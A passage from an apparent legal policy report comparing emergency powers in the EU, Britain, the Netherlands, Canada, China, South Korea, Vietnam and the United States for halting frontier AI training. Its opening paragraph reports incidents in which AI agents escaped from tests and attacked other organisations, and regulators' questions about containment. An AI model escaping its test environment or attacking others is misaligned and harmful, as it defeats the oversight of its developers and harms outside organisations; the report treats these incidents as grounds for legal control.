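The Commission may soon have to defend its interpretation. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It also asked whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers such escapes. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue the research exemption excludes testing from the Act.

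Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts accepted that theory, the Commission would have a better claim to supervise training. But it would still need the power to stop a training run, which Article 93 does not clearly provide.

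### Article 122 and emergency economic measures

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the EU's governments a broader power. The Council, where national ministers vote, may adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" on a proposal from the Commission, particularly if there are severe difficulties in supplying certain products. A measure passes if 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, vote for it, and the European Parliament has no vote.

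The Council can act quickly under Article 122. In July 2022, when Russia was cutting gas deliveries, the Commission proposed a regulation to reduce member states' gas use by 15 percent, and the Council adopted it 16 days later. The cut was voluntary at first, but the Council could make it compulsory by declaring an alert, so the regulation worked partly like a dormant statute. A second regulation that autumn capped the revenue of many electricity producers, which shows that the Council can also use the article to bind private companies.

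A use of emergency powers in December 2025 is closer to a halt. The Council prohibited financial institutions from returning about €210 billion in frozen assets to Russia's central bank, although Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban. Its purpose was largely foreign policy, but the Council justified it by citing the economic harm Russia's war was doing to Europe.

Under Article 122, the Council could also order every developer in the EU to stop training above a threshold, probably within a few weeks of a vote. It would have to explain how the ban related to the economic situation. This would be fairly easy after a wave of AI-enabled attacks on banks and power grids. If the only reason were a forecast about future models, a company could argue that the Council was using an economic power for a safety policy and bypassing the Parliament. The Parliament sued in 2025 over the use of Article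 122 for €150 billion in defence loans, so the article's limits are in dispute.

The treaty sets no maximum duration for such measures, though the Council has usually given them an end date. The Court of Justice can annul them. A halt of several years would be legally much safer as an ordinary EU law, which needs the Parliament's approval and often takes more than a year to pass.

### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

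The EU's newest emergency law, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, would be little help in carrying out an AI halt. It has applied since May 2026 and is a response to the closed borders and export bans of the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Council can activate an emergency mode for up to six months at a time if a crisis severely disrupts free movement or supply chains in the EU.

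In emergency mode, member states may not impose certain restrictions on one another's goods, services and workers. The Commission can ask companies for information about their stocks and production, and ask them to prioritize orders for essential goods. It cannot tell a company to stop producing something. The law also excludes semiconductors, because the EU's Chips Act has its own rules for shortages.

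### What member states can still do

National governments might have more freedom than the Commission to stop training. According to its preamble, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless the Act allows it. But if the research exemption takes training outside the Act, a government can argue that the Act does not prevent it from regulating training. A company that convinces the Commission that the exemption covers its training could therefore face a national halt order instead.

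National security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties. Article 347 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers cases where a state may have to disturb the internal market to carry out obligations it has accepted "for the purpose of maintaining peace and international security". A halt agreement could be drafted to fit that wording.

These provisions allow a national halt order, but each government still needs a domestic statute that authorises one. National judges may interpret older statutes strictly, as the German court did in the Biblis case. If only some member states had a suitable law, a developer could also move a run to a member state without one. An order under Article 122 would avoid that problem.

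### Britain's general emergency law

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers one of the broadest emergency powers in this comparison. Emergency regulations can do anything that an Act of Parliament could do, with a few exceptions, and the Act specifically mentions prohibiting "other specified activities". The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them alone if involving the King would cause serious delay.

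Ministers have to meet three conditions:

- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. It can be an event or a situation, inside or outside the country, that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, security.
- The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it.
- The need is urgent, because existing law would be too slow or might not be effective enough.

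The regulations must also be in proportion to the emergency. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones. Courts can strike them down, including for breaching human rights. The regulations cannot create a crime that carries more than three months in prison.

A ban on training would fit the Act's wording if it followed a serious incident. Deaths and the disruption of energy, money or communications all count as damage to human welfare, and no existing law would be enough to impose one. The first condition is harder to meet. Many supporters of a halt fear models that companies might build in a year or two, and such a danger is difficult to describe as "about to occur".

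No British government appears ever to have used Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. In March 2020 ministers relied on public health law instead and had Parliament pass the Coronavirus Act in six days. A British government usually controls the House of Commons, so it needs old emergency powers less than an American president does. The most likely use of the Civil Contingencies Act would be to stop AI training for a few weeks while Parliament passed a dedicated halt law. A halt based on the Act alone would need new regulations, and votes in both Houses, about twelve times a year.

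Geography also limits a British order. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it can train models on Google's computers in other countries. Regulations could forbid its staff in Britain to work on a training run, but colleagues elsewhere could continue it.

### Carrying out a Security Council decision

Britain's United Nations Act 1946 also allows the government to act if the UN Security Council calls on Britain to apply measures short of armed force. The government may then make whatever order appears "necessary or expedient" to apply them. The order goes to Parliament, but neither House has to approve it, and the order has no fixed expiry date. Unlike section 5 of the American law on UN participation, the British Act does not limit orders to dealings with foreigners.

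The British government could use this power only if the UN Security Council itself adopted the halt. A vote under a separate AI treaty would not count, and any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the resolution. If the United States and China both supported it, however, a resolution would be possible, and the British government could then issue a halt order within days.

The Supreme Court limited the 1946 Act in *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010). The Treasury had frozen the assets of several men suspected of links to terrorism, who then needed permission even for ordinary spending. A Security Council resolution required states to freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, but the British order also covered anyone the Treasury reasonably suspected of doing so. The court quashed that order because the Act's general words did not authorise ministers to go further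 than the resolution at the expense of basic rights. It also quashed part of a second order that left people on a UN list with no effective way to challenge their listing in court.

A halt order would have to follow the resolution closely. If the resolution banned runs above 10^27 operations, ministers could not use the Act to ban runs above 10^26. The order should also let companies challenge a finding that a run exceeds the threshold. An order that met both conditions would probably survive a court challenge, because a company that pauses a computation loses far less than a person who cannot buy food without a licence.

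Parliament can also close a legal gap quickly, as it did after *Ahmed*. The justices refused to delay the effect of their ruling, and within two weeks of the judgment Parliament had passed a temporary law that kept the assets frozen.

### The British cyber security bill

The UK Parliament is close to passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under cyber security regulations and let ministers direct regulated companies to deal with threats to national security. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the bill was still in Parliament at the end of that month.

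The direction power is meant for compromised computer systems, such as a hacked network. A training run on a secure network would not qualify unless officials could show that the model itself threatened the network. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes late amendments that would also let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers, but these amendments concern what critical services may buy.

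Some members of Parliament wanted much more. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* sets out a clause by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, backed by Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members, that would have let ministers gain "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system in it. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of using the powers, and the affected company could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises.

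The clause covered data centres used for training, but its trigger would not have suited a halt. The power applied only if an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of a computer network that posed a catastrophic risk. The system also had to be already available to many people in Britain or to essential services. A minister could therefore have cut off a training run only if it shared a building with such a system.

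*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords also called for emergency shutdown powers. The government rejected the idea in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available or other countries developed it. A power tied to an international vote would largely meet that objection.

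On 19 October the UK government proposed its own amendment, which would help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Later regulations would supply the details, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspection powers would help Britain check compliance with a halt, but ministers would still need another law to order one.

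### The Dutch order against Nexperia

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time, against the chipmaker Nexperia. The Act lets a minister give orders to keep important goods available for an emergency. Nexperia is a Dutch company, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, that makes simple chips for cars and electronics. Karremans said he feared that Nexperia's technology and production capacity would leave Europe.

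For one year, Nexperia could not move assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without the minister's permission, but production continued. Karremans did not need parliament's approval and did not announce the order until 12 October. Nexperia could challenge the order in the administrative courts. In a separate case brought by Nexperia's managers, an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive.

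China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which finish about 70 percent of its chips. Carmakers began to run short within weeks. After talks between the two governments, China eased its ban, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after signing it. The chief executive stayed suspended, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into how the company had been run.

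The Goods Availability Act would be a poor basis for stopping a training run. Like the Defense Production Act, it exists to secure supplies. It also concerns goods, while a training run is a use of computers the company already has.

Other Dutch emergency provisions are dormant until the government activates them by royal decree. The government must then immediately send parliament a bill on whether they should stay in force. It used this procedure in 2022 to require mayors to house refugees from Ukraine. None of these provisions appears to cover AI training, but a Dutch halt law could use the same procedure.

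Dutch control over chip equipment matters more to a halt than Dutch data centres do. ASML, in Veldhoven, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. The government can restrict exports of these machines without an emergency, because it already requires export licences for the country's most advanced chipmaking equipment. It has never allowed ASML to send an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. During a halt, it could also refuse licences for other destinations and limit the supply of spare parts that keep existing machines working.

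Like an American ban on chip imports, such restrictions would affect only later training runs, probably a year or more away. The 1952 Act might help slightly, for example by stopping a supplier from moving production abroad to avoid the licensing rules.

The Nexperia case also suggests that the Netherlands would struggle to keep up such pressure against the wishes of a large country. Within two months, China had made the order too damaging to maintain. If China and the United States both joined the halt, the Dutch government would have much less reason to fear retaliation. If either stayed out, Dutch export controls would be an obvious target for retaliation.

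### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada has the most detailed emergency law of the four, and its courts have recently enforced that law's requirements. The Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced the War Measures Act, which governments had used to detain people on a large scale. The cabinet may declare a national emergency if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an urgent, critical and temporary situation either seriously endangers Canadians and is more than a province can handle, or threatens the country's security. The situation must also be one that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively.

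The cabinet must also choose one of four kinds of emergency, and none suits an AI halt well:

| Kind of emergency | Cause | Lasts, unless renewed | Use in a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | Natural disaster, disease, accident or pollution | 90 days | An AI accident might qualify, but the powers mostly concern relief, travel and essential goods |
| Public order | Threats to the security of Canada | 30 days | Needs a threat such as espionage or serious political violence |
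| International | Intimidation, coercion or serious force involving another country | 60 days | Allows control of a whole industry, including its equipment, but a peaceful agreement is not coercion |
| War | Real or imminent war | 120 days | None |

The government must ask both Houses of Parliament to confirm a declaration, and either can end it. It must also hold an inquiry afterwards.

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government used Canada's Emergencies Act for the first time on 14 February 2022. Truck drivers and others protesting against Covid-19 rules had occupied central Ottawa for more than two weeks and blocked several border crossings. The government declared a public order emergency, banned some gatherings and told banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. The banks froze about 280. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151, and the government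 revoked it on 23 February, before the Senate had voted.

The inquiry concluded a year later, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test. But in January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable, because police could have dealt with most of the protests under existing law and economic disruption did not amount to serious violence. He also found that the measures had violated freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision in January 2026.

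Unless the Supreme Court of Canada disagrees, a cabinet that declared an emergency to honour an AI agreement would have to show evidence that fits the statutory definitions, and a vote by other governments would not be enough. The requirement that no other law can deal with the situation might be easy to meet, since Canada has no AI halt law. A bill that would have let a minister order companies to stop using dangerous AI systems died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. If the Security Council ordered the halt, Canada's own version of Britain's United Nations Act would be much more suitable.

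The rulings came long after the emergency ended, so they did not restore anyone's access to money in 2022. If a halt lasted for years, Canadian judges would have time to end it.

### The four compared

| | Who may order what | Finding needed | Duration | Review | Does it reach a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | The Commission may have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | EU courts | Probably not before release |
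| European Union, Article 122 | The Council may adopt emergency economic measures | That they suit the economic situation | Set by the Council | EU courts | Possibly, if the danger is economic |
| United Kingdom, Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers may ban almost any activity | An emergency that has occurred or is about to, with an urgent need for new rules | 30 days, renewable; 7 without Parliament's approval | Parliament and the courts | Yes, after a serious incident; doubtful on a forecast |
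| Netherlands, Goods Availability Act | A minister may control a company's goods and production | That goods must stay available for an emergency | One year in the Nexperia case | Administrative courts | Probably not |
| Canada, Emergencies Act | The cabinet may use the powers for the kind of emergency declared | A national emergency that no other law can deal with | 30 to 120 days, renewable | Parliament, the courts and an inquiry | Probably not, unless an AI accident or foreign coercion is involved |

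## Powers to stop AI development in China, South Korea and Vietnam

An international halt would probably collapse without China, because other countries would not keep their companies idle while Chinese developers caught up. China has no general AI law and no statute for halting AI training, but its officials can use a broad emergency law, several security laws, and considerable powers that no statute describes. South Korea and Vietnam have narrower laws that let officials suspend AI systems. Perez found binding rules on stopping in seven instruments, five of which come from these three countries.

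### China's Emergency Response Law

China's general emergency statute is the National People's Congress's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024). It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents that happen suddenly and cause, or may cause, serious social harm. Officials can issue orders under it without a vote and only have to file them promptly with the standing committee of the people's congress at their level of government.

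The powers depend on what has happened. According to a comparison of the final text with two earlier drafts by Wei (2024), officials may:

- close or restrict places exposed to a danger, once they have issued a high-level warning (Article 67);
- restrict or ban the use of equipment after an accident, and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse (Article 73);
- control buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a given area after a public security incident (Article 74);
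- take necessary control measures when an emergency seriously disrupts the national economy, if they belong to the State Council, which is China's cabinet, or a department it authorises (Article 75).

Article 73 would fit a training run well if an AI accident had already happened, since chips are equipment and training is a business activity, but an international vote to halt AI is not an accident. Officials may issue a warning as soon as an accident becomes more likely, which is a looser test than the British requirement that an emergency be "about to occur". However, the measures for the warning stage are mostly meant to protect people from a danger such as a flood, and they do not clearly allow officials to shut down the source of the danger.

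The law's limits would complicate a halt of several years. Officials must choose the least harmful of the suitable measures, lift them once the danger is under control, and state how long they expect the response to last. In *June 2024*, an issue of a newsletter about China's legislature, Changhao Wei (2024) welcomes the stronger limits but doubts that officials would follow them in a real emergency, given some of the drastic measures they took during the Covid-19 pandemic.

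### AI in the national emergency plan

In February 2025 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new national emergency plan. The text, reprinted in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), mentions "AI security" once, at the end of a long list of things officials should monitor, including earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual financial activity.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) takes the mention as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. It also cites President Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Chinese leaders do seem to take the subject seriously, but one entry in a monitoring list is weak evidence that they are ready to halt development. The plan does not list AI as a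 type of emergency. Officials would probably treat an AI incident as a cybersecurity or information security accident, which the country's internet regulator would handle.

The plan goes further than the statute on what officials may do before anything has happened. During a warning period they may suspend work, business and production where necessary, but only "in accordance with law", so they would still need a statute that allows it. Under the plan, officials should also respond decisively to extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. An official could quote that instruction to justify an AI halt.

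### The National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law

China's National Security Law of 2015 provides for security reviews of key technologies, information technology services and "other major matters and activities" that may affect national security, which is broad enough to include a frontier training run. But the law mostly assigns tasks to the state and has no procedure for ordering a company to stop. It also requires the state to speed up the development of strategic technologies, so officials who opposed a halt could cite it too.

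The National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the amendments add Article 20 on AI, raise fines and extend the law's reach abroad. According to CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight*, they also promise state support for AI research, algorithms and data infrastructure, along with stronger ethical oversight and risk monitoring. None of these changes creates a power to halt training. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the amendments as part of a turn towards rules for particular sectors, which makes a general AI statute with a halt power look less likely soon.

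An older part of the Cybersecurity Law may be more useful. It lets officials who find a serious security risk in a network summon the head of the company that operates it and require the company to remove the risk. Officials could try to describe a dangerous model in training as such a risk, although the law mainly addresses threats to networks and data.

### Rules for services offered to the public

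Article 21 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI lets regulators order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without coming under Article 21.

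The 2026 measures on human-like services are narrower still. They apply to services for the public that simulate human personality traits (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Under Article 24, a provider that discovers a major security threat must respond, for example by limiting functions or stopping the service. Article 30 lets regulators order a provider to stop if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $29,000).

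These rules give regulators some indirect influence over training. Zhang and colleagues explain that providers of the main public AI services must pass a security assessment and register before release. A developer that ignored a request to stop training might therefore never get permission to release the model. That would not deter a military project or a developer that planned to use the model only internally.

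Two other kinds of rules apply more directly to development. The first is a set of ethics review measures from March 2026, which cover AI activities in general, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Such reviews usually depend on committees inside the organisations doing the research, and these committees are unlikely to stop their employer's most important project. The second is a voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. It allows restrictions on further development of a model that crosses a "red line", for example by making biological weapons easier to obtain. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require every frontier developer to have a policy of this type.

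### Stopping an industry without a clear law

Formal authority matters less in China than in the other countries covered here because the state has many other ways to stop a company. It owns the main electricity grids and all urban land. Large companies usually have Party committees, and the State Council Information Office's white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), calls for the Party's "absolute leadership" over national security work. Most leading AI developers are private, but few executives would defy a direct instruction from the top of the Party.

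The closest precedent is China's 2021 crackdown on bitcoin mines, which, like AI data centres, keep buildings full of specialised chips running day and night. That spring, China had nearly half of the world's mining. A State Council committee called for the crackdown on 21 May, and provincial governments began closing mines within weeks. Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected sites by 20 June. The national government did not publish its main notice, which classed mining as an industry to be eliminated, until September.

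The crackdown was fast but incomplete. Researchers at the University of Cambridge, who locate miners by their internet addresses, estimated that China's share of world bitcoin mining fell to zero that July but was back to about a fifth by January 2022. They suspected that many miners had never stopped and had only disguised their location. A frontier training cluster is much harder to hide than a small mine, especially from the company that supplies its electricity. But the central government regards AI as a strategic technology, whereas it had little use for bitcoin, so local officials might expect it to tolerate some cheating on an AI halt.

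A Chinese company would also have little chance of overturning a halt in court. The Administrative Litigation Law bars lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and judges might well treat an order carrying out an international agreement as such an act.

### What foreign governments could see

If China's government used the Emergency Response Law, other governments could expect to see the order, because officials must promptly publish their emergency decisions. Wei's comparison shows that legislators removed an article in earlier drafts on keeping emergency information secret, although the separate law on state secrets still applies. However, nobody has to publish an instruction that a Party official gives a company in private.

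Foreign governments would then have to infer from other evidence that the company had stopped. Satellite images can show whether a data centre's cooling system is running, but not whether its chips are being used to train a model or to run one for customers. To find that out, inspectors would need access to the site and its computing logs. Foreign governments would have the same problem with a data centre in Texas, but they could at least read the order there to see what it covered.

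A private instruction is also easy to withdraw. If Chinese leaders suspected that the United States was cheating, they could let their companies resume without announcing it. They could also exempt a military laboratory from the start.

China could quickly pass a law to make its halt more visible. On 24 February 2020, early in the pandemic, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress banned eating wild land animals and the trade that supplied them, effective the same day. China also has a dormant statute of a sort in the Foreign Relations Law of 2023, which requires organisations and individuals in China to comply with binding Security Council sanctions once the foreign ministry announces them. The law would not cover a halt under a separate AI treaty, but the Standing Committee could adopt the same procedure for one.

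### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea has fewer frontier developers than China, but its companies make most of the advanced memory that AI chips need. It also has one of the few laws in the world that let an official demand that a developer shut down its AI system.

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to request an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can be made to anyone who develops the technology, uses it or provides a service with it. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse, according to the government's official English translation, which Perez reproduces.

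The article would work best against an AI system that was already hurting people. A developer in the middle of a training run could argue that its unfinished model posed no imminent threat, and that a vote by foreign governments did not change this. Economic damage would not be enough to invoke the article. The Act also does little to prepare for a halt, because the science minister can only recommend that companies build in the means to shut their systems down.

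The newer AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is more useful for finding large models than for stopping them. It requires developers to identify and reduce risks throughout the life of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. If an investigation finds that a company has violated this duty or certain others, the science minister can order it to stop or correct the violation. The minister cannot stop a company that has complied, and the maximum fine for disobeying an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

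South Korea's constitution offers two other routes. A properly concluded treaty has the same force as a domestic law, so negotiators could perhaps write a ban that applied to Korean companies directly. The president can also issue emergency economic orders with the force of law during a grave crisis, if there is no time to convene the National Assembly. The Assembly must approve such an order afterwards or it lapses. President Kim Young-sam used this power in 1993 to ban bank accounts under false names. President Yoon Suk Yeol's brief declaration of martial law in December 2024 led to his removal from office, so a successor would probably be cautious about using emergency powers on the basis of a forecast.

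### Vietnam and Japan

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Under Article 12, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can require a suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary. The article covers developers, but it applies only after an incident, so an international vote for a halt would not trigger it.

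Article 35, a temporary provision, comes closer to prevention because it lets the authorities suspend or end the operation of a system that poses a risk of serious harm, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. But it covers only systems that were already in operation when the law took effect, and only while they are being brought into compliance. The compliance period ends in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance. Vietnam has little frontier training to stop, so the gap in preventive powers would matter mainly if a foreign developer moved a training run there.

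Japan's 2025 AI law does not let the government order a halt. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and offer companies guidance, and companies are supposed to cooperate, but the law has no penalties. Japan would need new legislation to carry out a halt, unless companies stopped voluntarily.

### Chinese discretion and American doubts

A government deciding whether to join a halt would have almost opposite worries about China and the United States. It could be fairly sure that Beijing could stop Chinese companies, but much less sure that Beijing had stopped all of them or that they would stay stopped.

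In the United States, the order's legal basis would be in doubt, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act may not cover domestic training and the other old statutes also have gaps. But the process would be far more open. A company that sued would have to describe the order in court, and journalists and foreign diplomats could follow the case. Although the lawsuit would threaten the halt, it would also help other governments see whether the halt was working.

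Congress could remove much of the doubt about American authority by passing a statute before the vote. A Chinese statute would reassure other governments less, because the main uncertainty is what happens inside China's data centres. Those governments would probably want inspectors there from the first day, and China would find an agreement easier to accept if it could also inspect data centres in Texas.

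## Whether a legislature may let a law wait on an international event

If Congress passed a halt law before the international vote, whether an act was a crime in the United States would depend partly on what foreign governments did. A company facing prosecution would argue that Congress had given its lawmaking power to the president or to foreigners. American courts have heard versions of this argument since 1813 and have nearly always rejected it. Their decisions let outsiders affect when a ban starts, but give much less support for letting them decide what it covers.

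### Trade bans, tariffs and tobacco

The earliest case is *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1813. Britain and France were at war, and both interfered with American shipping. An 1809 Act had banned imports from both countries. It expired on 1 May 1810, and that day Congress passed a law that could bring it back. If the president proclaimed that one country had stopped interfering, and the other did not follow within three months, the ban would revive against the other.

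President Madison proclaimed in November 1810 that France had changed its policy, so the ban on British goods came back into force on 2 February 1811. Officials in New Orleans then seized the cargo of the *Aurora*, which had left Liverpool in December. The owner's lawyer, Joseph Ingersoll, argued that Congress had given a proclamation "the force of a law". The opposing lawyer replied that Congress had only prescribed how to prove a fact. The justices saw no reason why Congress could not revive the Act that imposed the ban "either expressly or conditionally".

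The justices did not ask whether France had really changed its policy. President Madison had certified the change based on a letter from Napoleon's foreign minister, but France kept seizing American ships. A dormant law can therefore wait on a foreign government's decision, and a doubtful certification may still bring it into force.

The law upheld in *Field v. Clark* (1892) left more to the president's judgment. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee, tea and hides free of duty, but required the president to suspend this for any country whose duties on American goods he considered unequal and unreasonable. The Act set the duties that would then apply. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, calling the president "the mere agent of the law-making department". Two justices disagreed, arguing that deciding what is unreasonable takes more than finding a fact.

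In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the president also chose the tariff rate. A 1922 Act let him raise or lower a duty by up to half to offset the difference between production costs at home and abroad. President Coolidge used it to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound. The Court upheld the Act because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" for him to follow. Chief Justice Taft added that Congress may let the executive decide when a law takes effect if the date depends on future conditions.

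In *Panama Refining v. Ryan* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down, by eight votes to one, a provision of the National Industrial Recovery Act that let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas. The provision did not specify when he should impose the ban, and it required no finding. Later that year the Court struck down another part of the Act, which let him approve codes of conduct for whole industries. It has not struck down a statute on nondelegation grounds since, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A law providing only that the president "may prohibit AI training" would look a lot like the oil provision.

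The law in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) depended on a forecast by the president. Congress had let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he first consulted other governments in the Americas and found that a ban might help restore peace. Prosecutors charged the Curtiss-Wright company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The Court upheld the law and suggested that Congress may delegate more freely in foreign affairs.

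The closest precedent for an international vote is *Currin v. Wallace* (1939). The Tobacco Inspection Act of 1935 let the agriculture secretary require inspections at a tobacco auction market, but only if two thirds of the growers who voted in a referendum approved. Warehouse owners and auctioneers in North Carolina sued. The Supreme Court held that the growers were not making law, because Congress had written the rules and only restricted when they would apply.

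A vote by two thirds of the parties to an AI agreement could work in the same way. The company would answer that foreign governments are nothing like American tobacco growers. It could cite *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for their competitors. Some governments voting for a halt would have AI companies of their own, which might gain if an American rival stopped. But *Currin*, decided three years later, distinguished the coal case because the coal producers had written the rules themselves, so *Currin* would be the better guide if Congress wrote the halt's rules.

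### The test that applies now

For a few years a stricter test seemed likely. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court upheld a law that let the attorney general decide whether its registration rules for sex offenders applied to people convicted before it passed. But four justices signalled support for reviving the nondelegation doctrine. In his dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself, but may let a rule's application depend on facts that the executive finds. He gave the *Brig Aurora* law as an example.

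The Court kept the older test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). By six votes to three, it upheld the law that lets the commission set the charges telephone companies pay to subsidise service in poor and rural areas. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The law must also let the courts and the public tell whether the agency has obeyed it. Congress must give an agency more guidance for a decision affecting the whole economy than for a technical one, such as defining a country grain elevator.

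A halt law with a threshold of 10^27 operations, a stated trigger and an end date would comfortably meet this test, and probably Gorsuch's as well. A law that let an official halt "dangerous AI development" whenever the public interest required it might survive under the Court's decisions so far, but it would be an attractive law to challenge. The three dissenters in *Consumers' Research* said that Congress must give far more detailed instructions when an agency regulates an entire industry. The Cato Institute's *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* points out that no precedent stops the Court from striking down a future law.

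The government could ask for a looser test because a halt concerns foreign affairs. Justice Brett Kavanaugh would probably be receptive, since he wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the nondelegation doctrine plays an even more limited role in national security and foreign policy. Congress also delegated broadly in this field from the start. Under a 1794 law, when Congress was not in session, the president could stop every ship in American ports from sailing if he thought public safety required it.

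Other justices would be harder to persuade. In *Learning Resources*, the tariff case, Gorsuch accepted a looser test only where the president has some constitutional power of his own. He also read *Curtiss-Wright* narrowly, as a case about one class of goods, two countries and a required finding. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in the same tariff case that Congress may freely delegate its power over foreign trade, but not its power to make rules that can deprive people of liberty or property. A ban on AI training in Texas, enforced with prison terms, would be a rule of the second kind. The drafters would be safer writing a law that passes the ordinary test.

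### If the Act names the event

Congress could write the event into the Act so that officials have nothing to decide. The ban could start, for example, on the day the agreement's secretariat records the vote. Congress did something similar in 1988, when it made changes to copyright law take effect on the date the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, entered into force for the United States.

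Such a law is very hard to attack on nondelegation grounds, because Congress has made every decision itself. The difficulty is fair notice. Ingersoll complained in 1813 that merchants faced penalties under a law when each had to judge for himself whether its condition had been met. An AI company could make the same complaint if governments disagreed about whether a vote was valid. Its executives might learn that they had committed a crime only when a judge settled the dispute. The dispute over the Supreme Court's "judgment" in the abortion cases shows how easily such disagreements can arise, even over a purely domestic event.

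Naming the event in the law also prevents the government from using its judgment when it needs to. A ban triggered by a vote would start even if the vote depended on a forged document, unless the law provided for that case.

### If an American official certifies the event

A certificate from the secretary of state would give companies a dated public document. The *Brig Aurora* law relied on a presidential proclamation in much the same way, and the laws upheld in *Field*, *Hampton* and *Curtiss-Wright* all gave the president more discretion than counting votes would require.

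Congress can add conditions without much legal risk. An 1815 law, for example, repealed certain American shipping duties against any country once the president was satisfied that the country had dropped its own. A halt law could similarly require a finding that other governments had ordered their companies to stop. This would reassure people who fear that the United States would stop alone, but each added finding gives a reluctant official another reason not to sign.

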